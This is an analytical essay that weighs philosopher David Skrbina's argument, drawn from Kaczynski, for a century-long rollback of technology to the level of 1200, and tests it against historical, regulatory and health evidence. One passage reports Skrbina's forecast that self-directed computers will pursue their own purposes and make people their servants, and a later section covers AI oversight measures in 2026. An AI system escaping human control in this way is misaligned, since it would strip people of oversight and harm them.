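# David Skrbina's case for dismantling the technological system rather than reforming it

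## Who Skrbina is and what the dispute is about

David Skrbina is an American philosopher who taught at the University of Michigan–Dearborn from 2003 to 2018. He argues that modern technologies, together with the organisations and habits that depend on them, form one interlocking system that people only partly control, and that no law or redesign will bring it back under control. He proposes withdrawing modern technology gradually, over about a century, until people live with roughly the tools of the year 1200. He is best known for his connection with Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician and murderer whom the press called the Unabomber. Skrbina exchanged letters with Kaczynski from 2003 and helped to get his writings into print. The two men agree on much of what is wrong with technology but disagree about what to do, so it matters which of them is making a given claim.

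### The terms, with the car as an example

Much of the argument depends on what it means to call technology a system. Anyone can sell their car, for example, but in a typical suburb shops, schools and jobs are all a drive away, and buses are few because nearly everybody drives. Roads depend on tax revenue, filling stations on refineries, and refineries on oil, and many jobs depend on all of these. The technological system is the same web of dependence extended to electricity, medicine, weapons and communications, and to the firms, governments and routines that could not run without them.

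In *A Revolutionary for Our Times*, his introduction to a collection of Kaczynski's writings, Skrbina (2010) observed that Henry Ford could not have anticipated the highway deaths, urban sprawl, oil wars and global warming that followed from mass motoring. He regards such surprises as an unavoidable part of advanced technology, and holds that the risk grows as a technology becomes more powerful and widespread. The example is good evidence that inventors fail to foresee the effects of their inventions, but weaker evidence for the separate claim that later generations cannot repair the damage.

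Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own rules and shapes society more than society shapes it. A determinist about cars would say that once engines and oil were cheap, motorways and suburbs would follow whatever voters wanted. Skrbina stops a little short of this view. In April 2019, on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Stephen Hsu, he described the system as "semi-autonomous", meaning that it follows its own imperatives but people still have some control over it. He had made a stronger claim in 2010, writing that technology "determines or shapes every course of action" in daily life. Whether people have some control matters to his case, because without any, a planned withdrawal would be as hopeless as reform.

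In this debate, reform means changing laws, uses or designs while keeping the system. For cars, that would include speed limits, seat belts, cleaner exhausts and electric motors. Revolution means ending the system, so mass motoring would disappear along with the refineries and the suburbs. Kaczynski advocated an anti-tech revolution that would make the system collapse. Skrbina proposes a slow, deliberate rollback, which he calls "creative reconstruction". He is willing to call this revolutionary too, because it would also end the system, though more gently.

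### From mathematics to the philosophy of technology

Skrbina studied mathematics, science and computing at the University of Michigan in the early 1980s and took a master's degree in mathematics in the mid-1990s. Kaczynski had earned a doctorate from the same graduate programme a generation earlier. Skrbina calls this a coincidence and said in 2019 that the two had never met.

As an undergraduate he began reading critics of technology, above all the French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul, whose *The Technological Society* came out in French in 1954 and in English ten years later. Ellul wrote about "technique", his term for every method that people have rationally worked out for efficiency, in politics and administration as much as in machinery. He thought that technique had become a self-driving force. Skrbina was reading Ellul a decade or so before anyone outside the case had seen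 Kaczynski's manifesto, which supports his main point that he did not get his scepticism from Kaczynski. He also told Manifold that he was reading Ellul well before the Unabomber's campaign began, but the dates do not support this, since the first bomb went off in 1978.

He finished a doctorate in philosophy in 2001 and started at Dearborn two years later. The campus had no course on the philosophy of technology and, by his account, neither did any other part of the University of Michigan, so he created one. Its reading pack ran from the ancient Greeks to recent critics and eventually became a textbook. *What Can We Learn from the Unabomber?* (2013), the programme entry for a panel at the SXSW technology festival in Austin, credits him with two books: *Confronting Technology* (2009), a student textbook that he edited, and *Panpsychism in the West* (2005), which is about the idea that mind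 is present throughout nature. He has a reputation in that field separate from his connection to Kaczynski. *Panpsychism in the news?* (2012), an academic blog post, introduced him as a leading panpsychist philosopher.

Skrbina was a senior lecturer at Dearborn, though press reports tend to call him a professor. He went on to teach a graduate course on technology and sustainability at the University of Helsinki in autumn 2020, according to *Anti-Technology and the Unabomber with David Skrbina* (2022), the notice for a podcast interview. He told a reporter for NBC News' *Tech vs. society* that he used email and a word processor, browsed the web a little, stayed off Facebook and had a television with an indoor aerial.

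### Kaczynski and the letters

Theodore Kaczynski, born in Chicago in 1942, entered Harvard at 16, took his doctorate at Michigan and taught mathematics at Berkeley for two years before settling on a plot of land in rural Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted bombs that killed three people and injured 23. The dead were Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store, Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, and Gilbert Murray, the president of the California Forestry Association. In 1995 he forced the publication of a roughly 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which the Washington Post printed that September. His brother David recognised the style and went to the FBI, which arrested Theodore in April 1996. According to Hewitt's *Theodore Kaczynski* (2023), he pleaded guilty to escape the death penalty; Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*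 stresses instead his refusal to hear his lawyers present him as insane. He received four life sentences in May 1998 and died in prison on 10 June 2023, aged 81.

When Skrbina was preparing his course in 2003, Kaczynski had been out of the news for years, and Skrbina did not know whether he was still alive. He wanted to teach the manifesto and find out whether Kaczynski had changed his mind about anything. In November he wrote to the prison in Colorado without much hope of a reply. He received a one-page handwritten note about two weeks later, and some twenty pages answering his questions about two weeks after that. Skrbina had made clear from the start that he wanted to discuss how the technological system works and what people could do about it, and that he was not interested in the trial, the motives or the life story. Kaczynski also preferred to discuss the technological system.

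Accounts differ on how many letters followed. Young (2012), in *The Unabomber's Pen Pal*, a profile for the Chronicle of Higher Education, put the number at more than 150. Skrbina later gave lower figures, over 100 in *On the Question of Technological Slavery* (2015) and well over 120 in the 2019 interview. Because the largest figure is the earliest, later letters cannot explain the gap. Perhaps one count included both sides of the correspondence and another did not. The exchange was long and serious by any of these counts.

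Skrbina proposed a book to Kaczynski in 2005, and the two spent two years looking for an American publisher. Editors would show interest, then say a few weeks later that their management had refused. In 2008 a small Swiss firm, Xenia, published French and English editions simultaneously. The English edition, *Road to Revolution*, had a small print run and no American distribution. Feral House, an independent American press, published a revised edition called *Technological Slavery* in 2010. It contains a corrected text of the manifesto, five essays that had not appeared before, and about a hundred pages of the correspondence, in which Kaczynski answers Skrbina's challenges. Skrbina says neither man made any money from the book.

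Accounts differ on Skrbina's relationship with Kaczynski by then. Young portrayed him as a sparring partner and something of a friend, who passed Kaczynski's writings to a private email list and at times spoke up for the message. Skrbina told NBC News, on the occasion of the 2013 panel in Austin, that Kaczynski was prickly and difficult and that his own interest was in the ideas. At the panel he debated Peter Ludlow, a philosopher at Northwestern University, before an audience of 400 or 500 people. Ludlow, himself a sceptic about technology, argued that there was nothing to learn from the manifesto and that the room was full only because its author had killed people. Skrbina conceded that the killings explain much of the interest, but replied that the ideas are far older than Kaczynski and that the problems are serious enough to justify using any occasion to discuss them. He has said repeatedly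 that he does not endorse the bombings.

### The texts behind the case

Skrbina has made his case mainly in five places:

- *A Revolutionary for Our Times* (2010), the introduction to *Technological Slavery*. Skrbina goes through the harms he blames on modern technology, from obesity and depression to climate change, condenses Kaczynski's argument into five steps, and defends the reading of a murderer's work.
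- *The Metaphysics of Technology* (2015), his main theoretical book. Skrbina treats the growth of order in the universe as itself a technological process, so that human tools continue something far older than humanity. He calls this universal process the "pantechnikon". The second half argues for technological determinism and replies to objections.
- *On the Question of Technological Slavery* (2015), an answer to the journalists Thomas Campbell and Michael Lipkin, whose essay on Kaczynski had appeared in The American Reader in 2013. Skrbina complains that they discuss the man's psychology and hardly touch his argument.
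- The Manifold interview (April 2019), in which Hsu and a co-host press him on child mortality, on rival powers that might refuse to give anything up, and on violence. It is the fullest record of Skrbina under questioning.
- *Creative Reconstruction of the Technological Society* (2021), a chapter for Oxford University Press, where he proposes the "slow but steady retraction of modern technology" as a route to sustainability.

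All five predate the chatbots that brought AI into daily use from late 2022, and their examples are cars, television, mobile phones and nuclear weapons.

Skrbina has also tried to organise. The 2022 interview notice invites listeners to join his "Anti-Tech Collective". Guests on its podcast include a man who left the technology industry to raise goats and two women who keep a roof garden in Alexandria, projects that fall well short of revolution. In June 2023, eleven days after Kaczynski's death, Skrbina spent an hour and a half discussing Kaczynski's life and ideas on the podcast of the white nationalist outlet Counter-Currents (*David Skrbina on Ted Kaczynski*, 2023). Interest in Kaczynski was high that month. The Irish Times' *‘His concerns seem prescient in retrospect’* (2023) reported that Elon Musk had tweeted that Kaczynski "might not be wrong" about technology, and that the conservative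 writer Sohrab Ahmari was warning of a "Unabomber right". Skrbina maintains that the question of technology cuts across left and right.

### What is in dispute

The argument at the centre of all this is Kaczynski's, in the form that Skrbina gave it in 2010:

1. Human beings evolved under primitive, low-technology conditions, and these are their natural state.
2. Present society differs radically from that state and puts unprecedented stress on people and on nature.
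3. The stress will get much worse, until the system completely manipulates and moulds people to serve its needs.
4. No reform of the system can avoid this outcome.
5. Therefore the system must be brought to an end.

Skrbina judged the logic sound and invited readers to attack the premises instead. He listed some possible objections: the stresses might not grow, reform might be possible, or a revolution might be justified but futile. The argument also requires a premise missing from that list, that ending the system would do less harm than living with it. Skrbina came close to supplying this premise in his reply to Campbell and Lipkin, where he described Kaczynski's conclusion as a choice between "big, but survivable, pain now, or catastrophic pain later". His own 2021 chapter reaches a milder conclusion, calling a gradual retraction of technology "one promising long-term solution", which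 leaves room for others.

Hsu noticed that the argument combines two worries. One is the mismatch argument, the claim that people evolved for a simple life and suffer when they live otherwise. The other is that ever more powerful technology may end in a catastrophe. Either could be true without the other, since people might be at ease in a high-technology world and still destroy themselves. Skrbina replied that both problems come from the way technology develops and call for a single analysis. That may be right in theory, but each claim still needs its own evidence, because figures on depression do not help estimate the odds of a nuclear war.

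Few academics have tested these ideas in detail. *The Unabomber's Ethics*, a paper that aims to expose the flaws in Kaczynski's philosophy, names Skrbina as the only academic philosopher to have examined it closely before, and describes him as very sympathetic to it. As evidence of wider support, Skrbina has twice cited a 2005 consumer survey by the research firm Forrester that classed 51% of North Americans as "technological pessimists". But Skrbina himself says that category includes people who are merely indifferent to technology, which is much weaker than wanting to give it up.

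The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. If speed limits, safety rules and treaties can keep the harms within bounds, then the first three steps describe problems to work on, and neither a collapse nor a century of rollback is necessary.

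## Why Skrbina thinks reform cannot work

The fourth and most ambitious step of the argument Skrbina took from Kaczynski is that no reform can prevent the outcome. Skrbina needs to show that reform cannot work, and a list of past failures would not prove that.

Skrbina argues that reform cannot work. He bases this on a theory about the universe and on practical observations about governments, armies and rivals. The practical observations support his claim much better than the theory does.

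### The pantechnikon

The theory comes from *The Metaphysics of Technology* and begins with two Greek words, *techne*, meaning craft or making, and *logos*, meaning order or reason. Heraclitus and the early Stoics saw logos as a divine principle that orders the cosmos. Seng (2016) reviews the book in *David Skrbina. The Metaphysics of Technology* and explains that Skrbina joins the two ideas by treating everything that comes into being as a creation, and all creation as techne. Aristotle distinguished what people make from what nature makes, but Skrbina attributes that distinction to human bias. In his view, an eye and a telephone are products of the same process, the pantechnikon.

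Skrbina argues for determinism on the grounds that people are subject to physical forces, and that one of these forces is a drive towards order. He says this drive has pushed evolution towards greater complexity and intelligence, and he compares it to gravity, which operates whatever anybody wants.

Skrbina divides the human part of this history into two phases. In the "anthropogenic" phase, which began with fire and the first simple tools, technology served human purposes and allowed culture to flourish. This phase lasted until about 1200, when he says the European Renaissance began, so he picks that date for the rollback. In the "autogenic" phase, technology directs itself. He thought this phase had not fully arrived but soon would, with self-aware computers, nanomachines and engineered life that serve their own purposes. People would then become the machines' servants or raw material.

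Skrbina's claim that order prevails in the long run is doubtful as physics and contradicts the usual view of the far future. Order does grow where energy flows through matter, as it does on the Earth's surface, but the second law of thermodynamics holds that disorder increases overall. A general drive towards order would also be very little help in predicting the details of any particular technology, such as which gas a country will use in its refrigerators.

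Seng thought the book an important contribution but criticized its central idea. Skrbina accuses Ellul, Heidegger and the American philosopher Albert Borgmann of mysticism, and Seng found it hard to see how a pantheistic principle behind everything that comes into being avoids the same charge. Seng's objection seems fair, because it is hard to think of anything that would count against the pantechnikon. For example, whether the world gave up cars or kept them, the result would equally be a product of techne and logos.

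### Whether a law of nature leaves room for a rollback

If technology advances by a law like gravity, it is unclear how anyone could withdraw it. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, distinguishes two relevant meanings of determinism. In the strict sense, the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future course of social change. In a looser, historical sense, technology shapes and limits what societies do but need not make any one course necessary. Swer says hardly anyone has ever advocated the strict version.

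Skrbina comes close to saying that people cannot control how technology develops when he compares it to gravity, though that view would rule out his own rollback. On Manifold he took a less strict view, saying that people have "a controlling role in how technology evolves". The publisher's summary of his book *The Metaphysics of Technology* is less strict still, saying that philosophical analysis can help mitigate the risks.

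A defender could reply that people can resist laws of nature locally, as they do when they dam a river, so a determined society might hold technology at the level of 1200. But the same society might instead hold it at the level of 1950, or keep most of its technology and ban the worst. The pantechnikon does not explain why only the lowest level could be held. The fourth step therefore has to rest on evidence about how societies handle technology.

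### Replies from the study of technology

Many scholars who study that question reject determinism altogether. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg recalled that determinism spread widely through the humanities and social sciences after the Second World War, and that scholars later largely abandoned it for views that allow for cultural variety. One such view, the social construction of technology, holds that people are the main source of change in both machines and society. Its standard example is the bicycle. Several designs competed in the 1880s, and the winning one succeeded partly because of what different groups of riders wanted, such as speed, safety or a machine that women could ride in a skirt. A more moderate view, the social shaping of technology, holds that society and technology influence each other and that people can learn to limit the harm.

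Skrbina takes Andrew Feenberg as his representative of social construction and replies that by concentrating on the human role "we miss the larger metaphysical context", in which humans are themselves a type of technology. That changes the subject, because whether a parliament can ban a chemical does not depend on whether its members count as technology. In *Questioning Technology*, Feenberg identifies what is at stake politically: if technology has an essence that stays the same whatever happens to particular devices, reform may be useful in practice but has no bearing on the philosophical problem.

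Skrbina could better reply that the bicycle story shows people choosing between designs that were all new machines. It does not show a society choosing to have less technology, or stopping something that its rivals wanted. People who are not hostile to technology share this worry. In *Technology*, Berg credits technology with relieving suffering and improving lives, but also finds its development almost deterministic ("what can be done will be done"), with little room for public debate and regulation.

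### The practical obstacles

One obstacle is that many remedies adapt people to the system without changing it. Skrbina made this point on Manifold while explaining Kaczynski's argument, citing entertainment, drugs and medicines that help people function in an unhealthy environment. This reasonably describes some uses of antidepressants, but not a rule that removes a poison from petrol, which changes the fuel without requiring the people who breathe the fumes to adapt.

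Skrbina himself argues that technology has unforeseen harms. People often excuse such harms as an unavoidable part of learning. Skrbina replied in 2010 that this would be acceptable only if the harms were predictable, limited, manageable and fairly shared, and if the gains were real improvements. He agreed with Kaczynski that none of these conditions is met. Among his examples were the early coal miners, who could not know that coal would disrupt the climate. But the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that extra carbon dioxide would warm the planet, almost a century before governments signed a climate treaty. The science was unsettled for much of that time, but since then money and politics have delayed action more than ignorance has.

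Skrbina also holds that governments and militaries are the main force driving technology. He told Manifold that their leaders either do not understand that technology tends to produce the opposite of what they intend, or do not care. If so, regulation would require the state to restrain something it wants. This argument is persuasive for weapons and surveillance, but less so for cars and televisions, which companies sold to willing buyers. It also creates a problem for Skrbina's own proposal, because a rollback would need the cooperation of the same states.

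Skrbina's best reason is rivalry. In *Was the Unabomber Right All Along?*, a 2018 conversation with Barrett, he said that when someone proposes holding a technology back, its defenders answer that a competitor or an enemy will develop it anyway, "so we have to do it". He found it ironic that people who claim to control technology keep saying they have no choice. Rivalry would explain how well-informed and well-meaning governments could all end up doing something none of them wanted.

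Countries deal with such problems mainly through treaties with inspections and penalties, and Skrbina proposes to do the same. He suggested to Barrett an international appeal to give up the most dangerous technologies first. On Manifold he said that countries could retreat step by step, verify each other's progress and penalise those who refused, and he cited nuclear disarmament as a model. But these are also the tools of regulation, and if governments could use them to dismantle modern industry, they could presumably use them for the much smaller job of controlling a dozen dangerous technologies. Skrbina might answer that a partial agreement leaves a system that keeps producing new dangers, so the regulators never finish. That is a serious point, but it shows that reform is endless rather than impossible.

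### Regulation and appropriate technology

Skrbina says little directly about regulation. In the 2010 introduction he asks whether people should turn to their leaders for help, or wait for scientists and technologists to save them, and exclaims at the irony of looking "to technology to save us from itself". He is objecting there to technical fixes more than to laws. The broadest statement, that "all major social problems are ultimately technological problems", is in the summary of his chapter in *Sustainability beyond technology* (Heikkurinen and Ruuska, 2021). If that were true, laws that left the technology in place would treat only symptoms. But slavery, famine and religious war already existed in 1200. Skrbina could trace them to older tools such as the plough and the sword, but then the claim would no longer single out modern technology.

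Appropriate technology means choosing small-scale tools that suit local people and surroundings and that those people can manage themselves. Skrbina does not discuss it by name in the 2010 introduction or on Manifold, but one passage in the introduction sounds much like it. He writes that humans have always used tools, so the question is what level of technology to use. He says we can choose "simple, natural, manageable, biodegradable tools" or complex, toxic ones that enslave us.

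Skrbina and supporters of appropriate technology probably disagree about scale. He wants a whole society to settle at a lower level of technology, while they may be content to put solar panels on a village clinic. But the American political theorist Langdon Winner thought that decentralised solar energy and many similar changes could add up to a technological revolution and a more democratic society, according to *Techne and Politeia Revisited*, an essay on his work. Skrbina could object that solar panels come from mines, factories and container ships, so the village would still depend on the system. Even so, he concedes in his remark that people can choose their tools, and it is hard to see why they could choose a level for everything at once but not decide case by case.

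Reform can also go well beyond small adjustments without dismantling the technological system. Brey (2017) criticises "ecological modernisation", the strategy of making production and consumption cleaner within existing institutions, as probably insufficient, and wants a fundamental reform of people's values about the quality of life and how to achieve it. An argument that modest reform fails does not show that this more ambitious kind would fail.

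### What happened when governments tried

Skrbina's 2010 list of unforeseen disasters includes chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in aerosols and refrigerators. Controlling them is also the best-known success of environmental regulation. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. They have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. In their *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Some of the replacement gases do not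 deplete ozone but strongly warm the climate. Skrbina would predict this kind of new problem, but governments amended the treaty in 2016 to cut those gases too.

Leaded petrol is a less favourable case for reform. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found in 1921 that lead stopped engines from knocking. The fuel went on sale in 1923, and within two years workers making the additive had died of lead poisoning. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Phasing it out brought large benefits. In the United States, the average level of lead in young children's blood fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to less than 1 by the mid-2010s. But the fuel was on sale for 98 years, and Skrbina could fairly say that the world may not have that long to deal with a more dangerous technology.

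The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. Barrett nonetheless told Skrbina that no modern Western society had ever consciously given up a technology, and Skrbina did not dispute it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the entire class of weapons and has more than 180 member states. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a programme employing tens of thousands of people despite having signed it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Still, no government openly keeps biological weapons today.

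These were fairly easy cases. CFCs and lead had affordable substitutes, and many generals doubted that germs were much use in battle. Fossil fuels are harder to give up. Carbon dioxide emissions from them rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024, despite three decades of climate treaties. Reform seems to work when few powerful people stand to lose much by it. That should worry anyone relying on reform, but it is far from proving that reform cannot work.

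Kaczynski (2010) answered examples like these in the foreword to his collected writings, *Technological Slavery*. He granted that people can decide what to do with "a particular item of technology", but argued that they cannot control the overall development of technology or its long-term consequences. This argument fits Skrbina's description of a semi-autonomous system. It is also coherent, because people can control individual parts of a system without controlling the whole, just as a city can close any one of its roads and still fill up with traffic.

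Defenders of the argument can then dismiss every success as just another item, so no reform could be evidence against them unless they say in advance what would change their minds. One fair test would be a lasting limit on a technology that is profitable, useful to armies and hard to replace. Another would be a long decline in the overall danger while technology kept advancing. The limits on nuclear weapons partly pass, since the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, and only nine countries have them. But 12,000 is still enough for a catastrophe, and Hsu pointed out to Skrbina that countries enforce the limits with large nuclear arsenals of their own.

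### AI as a present test

Artificial intelligence comes closer to a full test of Skrbina's claim that reform cannot work, because it is profitable, useful to armies and suited to many purposes. It is central to the self-directed phase he predicted, and he told Barrett in 2018 that the threat from it was "definitely real". By late 2026 governments and companies were taking measures to control it.

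In the United States these measures were voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls were not due until a month later.

International efforts were looser. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings of serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries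 to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, November 2026).

The situation so far largely fits the rivalry argument, since the two strongest powers are outside the Paris agreement and nobody is bound by a common limit. But early agreements are often weak. The 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone set no limits on CFCs, and binding cuts followed two years later. If companies miss their deadlines and governments excuse them because a rival is pressing ahead, Skrbina's case will be stronger. The claim that people can control only particular items will be much harder to defend if the main powers agree to a binding limit that keeps a profitable and militarily useful system out of use for years.

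## The plan to return to the tools of about 1200

If people cannot control modern technology piece by piece, the alternative is to stop using it. Skrbina's plan for doing so, creative reconstruction, is a century-long withdrawal to roughly the tools of 1200. In *Creative Reconstruction of the Technological Society*, written for the collection edited by Heikkurinen and Ruuska, he and Renee Kordie propose to keep "that which is truly valuable in life" while making society sustainable.

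Skrbina wants to go slowly to spare lives. When Barrett remarked that almost everybody would die if technology vanished overnight, Skrbina agreed. He said that over decades or a century, people would get used to going without things and could judge their progress along the way.

### How the withdrawal would work

The plan needs a rough global consensus, perhaps reached through the United Nations. Each country would give up technologies at its own pace, starting with the most dangerous. Countries would face inspections and penalties modelled on those for nuclear disarmament. The more advanced countries would have to promise not to exploit the rest.

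Skrbina doubts that argument alone will get the plan started. He told Manifold that it will probably take a catastrophe. He hopes it will be limited, but thought hundreds of thousands or even millions of people might have to die. People would also have to blame the technology itself rather than terrorists or germs.

Events since then give his theory little support. Covid-19 appeared within a year of the interview and caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Many people suspected a laboratory accident, but governments relied on new vaccines and more computing instead of rolling technology back. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 is a better example for Skrbina. Germany shut eight reactors within months and its last three in 2023, though it kept generating electricity by other means.

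Skrbina left much of the plan open in both interviews. He did not say which technologies would be removed after the most dangerous ones, when hospitals would lose their equipment, or who would settle disputes. He acknowledged to Manifold that many details "would have to be mapped out".

It is also unclear whose agreement counts. Hsu's co-host, Corey Washington, pointed out that most people would refuse to live a thousand years ago. Skrbina replied that the masses tend to see technology's benefits and miss its harms, and that opinion polls cannot settle the question. He may be right that people overlook slow harms, but a plan that asks billions of people to give up electricity can hardly succeed unless they consent or somebody forces them.

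### Why 1200?

Skrbina calls 1200 the early Renaissance, although most historians date the Renaissance from the fourteenth century. Europe then had iron tools, watermills and handwritten books. According to *Far From Dark*, an essay on medieval achievements, the compass was just becoming common and spectacles arrived around 1270, so a strict cut-off would exclude spectacles. China already had printing and gunpowder, so a worldwide limit would also have to specify which region's technology in 1200 it meant.

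The mismatch argument suggests a much earlier date. In his 2010 introduction to Kaczynski's writings, Skrbina compared the two million years of the human genus to the life of a 50-year-old man, with farms, villages and cities taking up only the last three months. He imagined giving a hunter-gatherer one month on a farm, one in a village and one in ever larger cities, with jets and computers on the final day, then leaving him in a suburb with a suit and a few dollars. He argued that we are no better prepared than this man, because our bodies have hardly changed since the Stone Age.

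On that scale, the eight centuries since 1200 last about a week, so going back to 1200 would leave the man with nearly all of his three bewildering months. Most of the change in machines and energy did come in that last week, as Skrbina could answer, but farming had already transformed diet, work and settlement. When Hsu mentioned that the first farmers were shorter and had worse teeth than the hunter-gatherers before them, Skrbina conceded that 1200 "may not be sufficient" and that a life before agriculture may be the best people can do. The world before farming probably held only a few million people.

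His worry about runaway technology suggests a much later date. Ruuska and Heikkurinen (2023), in *Kokoava ote teknologiaan*, cite Skrbina and Kordie for the view that the age of modern technology began with industrialisation. Skrbina told Manifold that the system took on a life of its own after the Industrial Revolution. If so, a return to about 1700 might be enough. The year 1200 therefore falls between the dates his two main worries support, and neither worry gives much reason to choose it.

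### The health evidence

Skrbina's case for the benefits of rollback depends heavily on the claim that technology causes modern illness. To show this for a given illness, he would need to compare rates of the illness before and after the technology arrived, or between similar groups that differ in their use of it. Few of the figures in his introduction to Kaczynski's writings allow such a comparison.

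Skrbina wrote that 26% of Americans can be classified as mentally ill. The number matches the result of a national survey of about 9,000 adults, published in 2005. The survey counted everyone who had met the criteria for a disorder in the previous year, including phobias, and the researchers rated about 40% of the cases as mild. No comparable survey exists from 1200, so the figure cannot show whether mental illness has risen since then.

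He also cited the use of antipsychotic drugs among children, which rose from 3.9 to 7.7 per 10,000 in Britain over 13 years and from 23 to 45 per 10,000 in the United States over five. But the American rate was about six times the British rate, although the two countries have much the same technology. This suggests that medical habits explain a good deal of the prescribing.

The causal link is much clearer for road accidents, which Skrbina said kill 1.3 million people each year. (The World Health Organization estimated 1.19 million for 2021.) Nearly all of these people would have survived the day without motor vehicles. But road accidents kill about 2 in every 100,000 people each year in Sweden, compared with about 15 worldwide, even though Swedes have plenty of cars. So the road figures are also good evidence for reform.

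Skrbina's evidence on schools comes from an American government study of 16 educational software products, which covered more than 9,400 pupils in 132 schools and found no gain in test scores. The researchers chose at random which teachers would use the software, so the study is strong evidence about the software's effect on scores. But it shows only that some products failed to help. Pupils in both groups lived in the same technological society, so the study did not test the effect of leaving it.

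Skrbina told Manifold that the ancient Greeks had no word for depression and that the condition seems not to have existed then, though he admitted that his claim was "hard to prove either way". Washington objected that people can have an illness without having a word for it. The Greeks did have a word, *melancholia*, meaning black bile. The Hippocratic *Aphorisms*, written around 400 BC, list lasting fear or sadness as a sign of it. The term was broader than modern depression and also covered some forms of madness. But the *Problems*, a collection attributed to Aristotle, discusses despair and suicide under the same heading, and names Socrates among the melancholics.

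People who live with little modern technology provide better evidence for the mismatch argument. The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia hunt, fish and grow crops by hand. A 2017 study in The Lancet found that they had the lowest levels of coronary artery disease on record, and that 85% of those scanned had no calcium in their heart arteries. This supports Skrbina's view that modern diets and sedentary work cause disease. But researchers have also found depression among the Tsimane, linked to inflammation, and many Tsimane die in childhood.

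Washington offered Skrbina another piece of evidence from Sebastian Junger's book *Tribe*. In colonial America, settlers' children captured by Native Americans often refused to return home, while captives rarely made the opposite choice. Washington thought equality and a sense of purpose explained this. If he is right, people may miss close communities more than simple tools, and a rollback would not necessarily restore those communities. English peasants in 1200 had simple tools, but many could not legally leave their lord's land.

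### Deaths then and now

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that people have become safer and healthier as societies have advanced. When Washington raised this, Skrbina replied that the world now has ten to twenty times as many people as in 1200, so total death and suffering must have increased. Hsu answered that Pinker was comparing rates, meaning the risk to each person. Skrbina then compared modern life to a perfect prison, where nobody gets hurt but everyone is enslaved.

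A total is a poor measure of whether life has improved, because it rises whenever more people are born, even if each of them is better off. Total happiness may have risen too. The risk per person matters more to anyone choosing which century to live in.

The largest difference in death rates is in childhood. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson collected records from many societies for a 2013 paper and found that, in historical populations, about 27% of infants died in their first year and 46% of children died before adulthood. Their figures for hunter-gatherers were almost the same, so going back further than 1200 would not have helped. In 2023 the United Nations put deaths before the age of five at 3.7% of births.

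For children, Skrbina is probably wrong even about the total. If the 400 million people of 1200 had about 16 million babies a year, a typical premodern birth rate, more than 7 million of those children would have died before growing up. Today, fewer than 6 million children under 15 die each year, in a population twenty times as large.

The figures for violent death are less clear. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated in 2003 that England in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had about 23 homicides a year per 100,000 people. The world rate is now just under 6. Skrbina also wants to count car crashes, and adding road deaths and recent war deaths brings the modern world rate to about 23. But the medieval figure leaves out wars and accidents. In England today, homicides and road deaths together come to about 4 per 100,000.

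These rates also leave out the danger that concerns Skrbina most. A nuclear war could wipe out centuries of progress in an afternoon, and the peaceful years before it would then look like luck. That possibility is a good reason to worry about nuclear weapons, but a much weaker reason to give up vaccines.

Skrbina could fairly reply that a future society with medieval tools would still have modern knowledge. Midwives could wash their hands, families could boil water and treat diarrhoea with salt and sugar, and doctors could inoculate people with cowpox, as Edward Jenner did in 1796. These measures might save many children, but they would not replace antibiotics, insulin or most surgery. A speaker in The MIT Press Reader's *The Collapse Is Coming. Will Humanity Adapt?* recalls that a burst appendix at 21 would have been fatal without modern medicine.

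Skrbina told Hsu that it remains to be seen whether the plan would improve or harm health overall, yet he puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep advanced technology. That burden is reasonable for someone releasing a new and dangerous machine, but a plan to withdraw medicines that already work needs at least as much proof.

### Athens

Skrbina argued that people could live well with few tools, citing Athens in about 500 BC, which produced great philosophy and art with four or five metals, simple machines and farming. Hsu replied that Athens was an aristocratic society built on slavery. Skrbina called the slavery incidental and cited Socrates, a poor stonemason, as proof that anyone can take part in intellectual life.

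Athens proves that high culture needs little technology, but it does not show how many people could share in that culture. Estimates of the enslaved population vary widely, but commonly range from a fifth to a third of the inhabitants. Thousands of slaves at Laurion mined silver, which paid for much of the Athenian fleet. Even Socrates depended partly on other people's leisure. In Plato's *Apology*, he says that the young men who followed him had the most free time and came from the richest families.

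A society with the same tools might manage without slaves, as Skrbina supposes, but somebody would still have to do the work. San José State University's *Medieval European history* describes the farmer's working day as very difficult even after improvements such as the redesigned plough. Skrbina complains that modern people never have enough time, but most people in 1200 spent their lives producing food.

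### What would happen to eight billion people

In the Kaczynski introduction, Skrbina called the "exploding global population" a direct result of advanced farming and health care. If so, withdrawing them should make the population fall. He compared the population of 400 million in 1200 with today's 8 billion, which can illustrate the scale of the problem, but he did not propose the earlier figure as a target.

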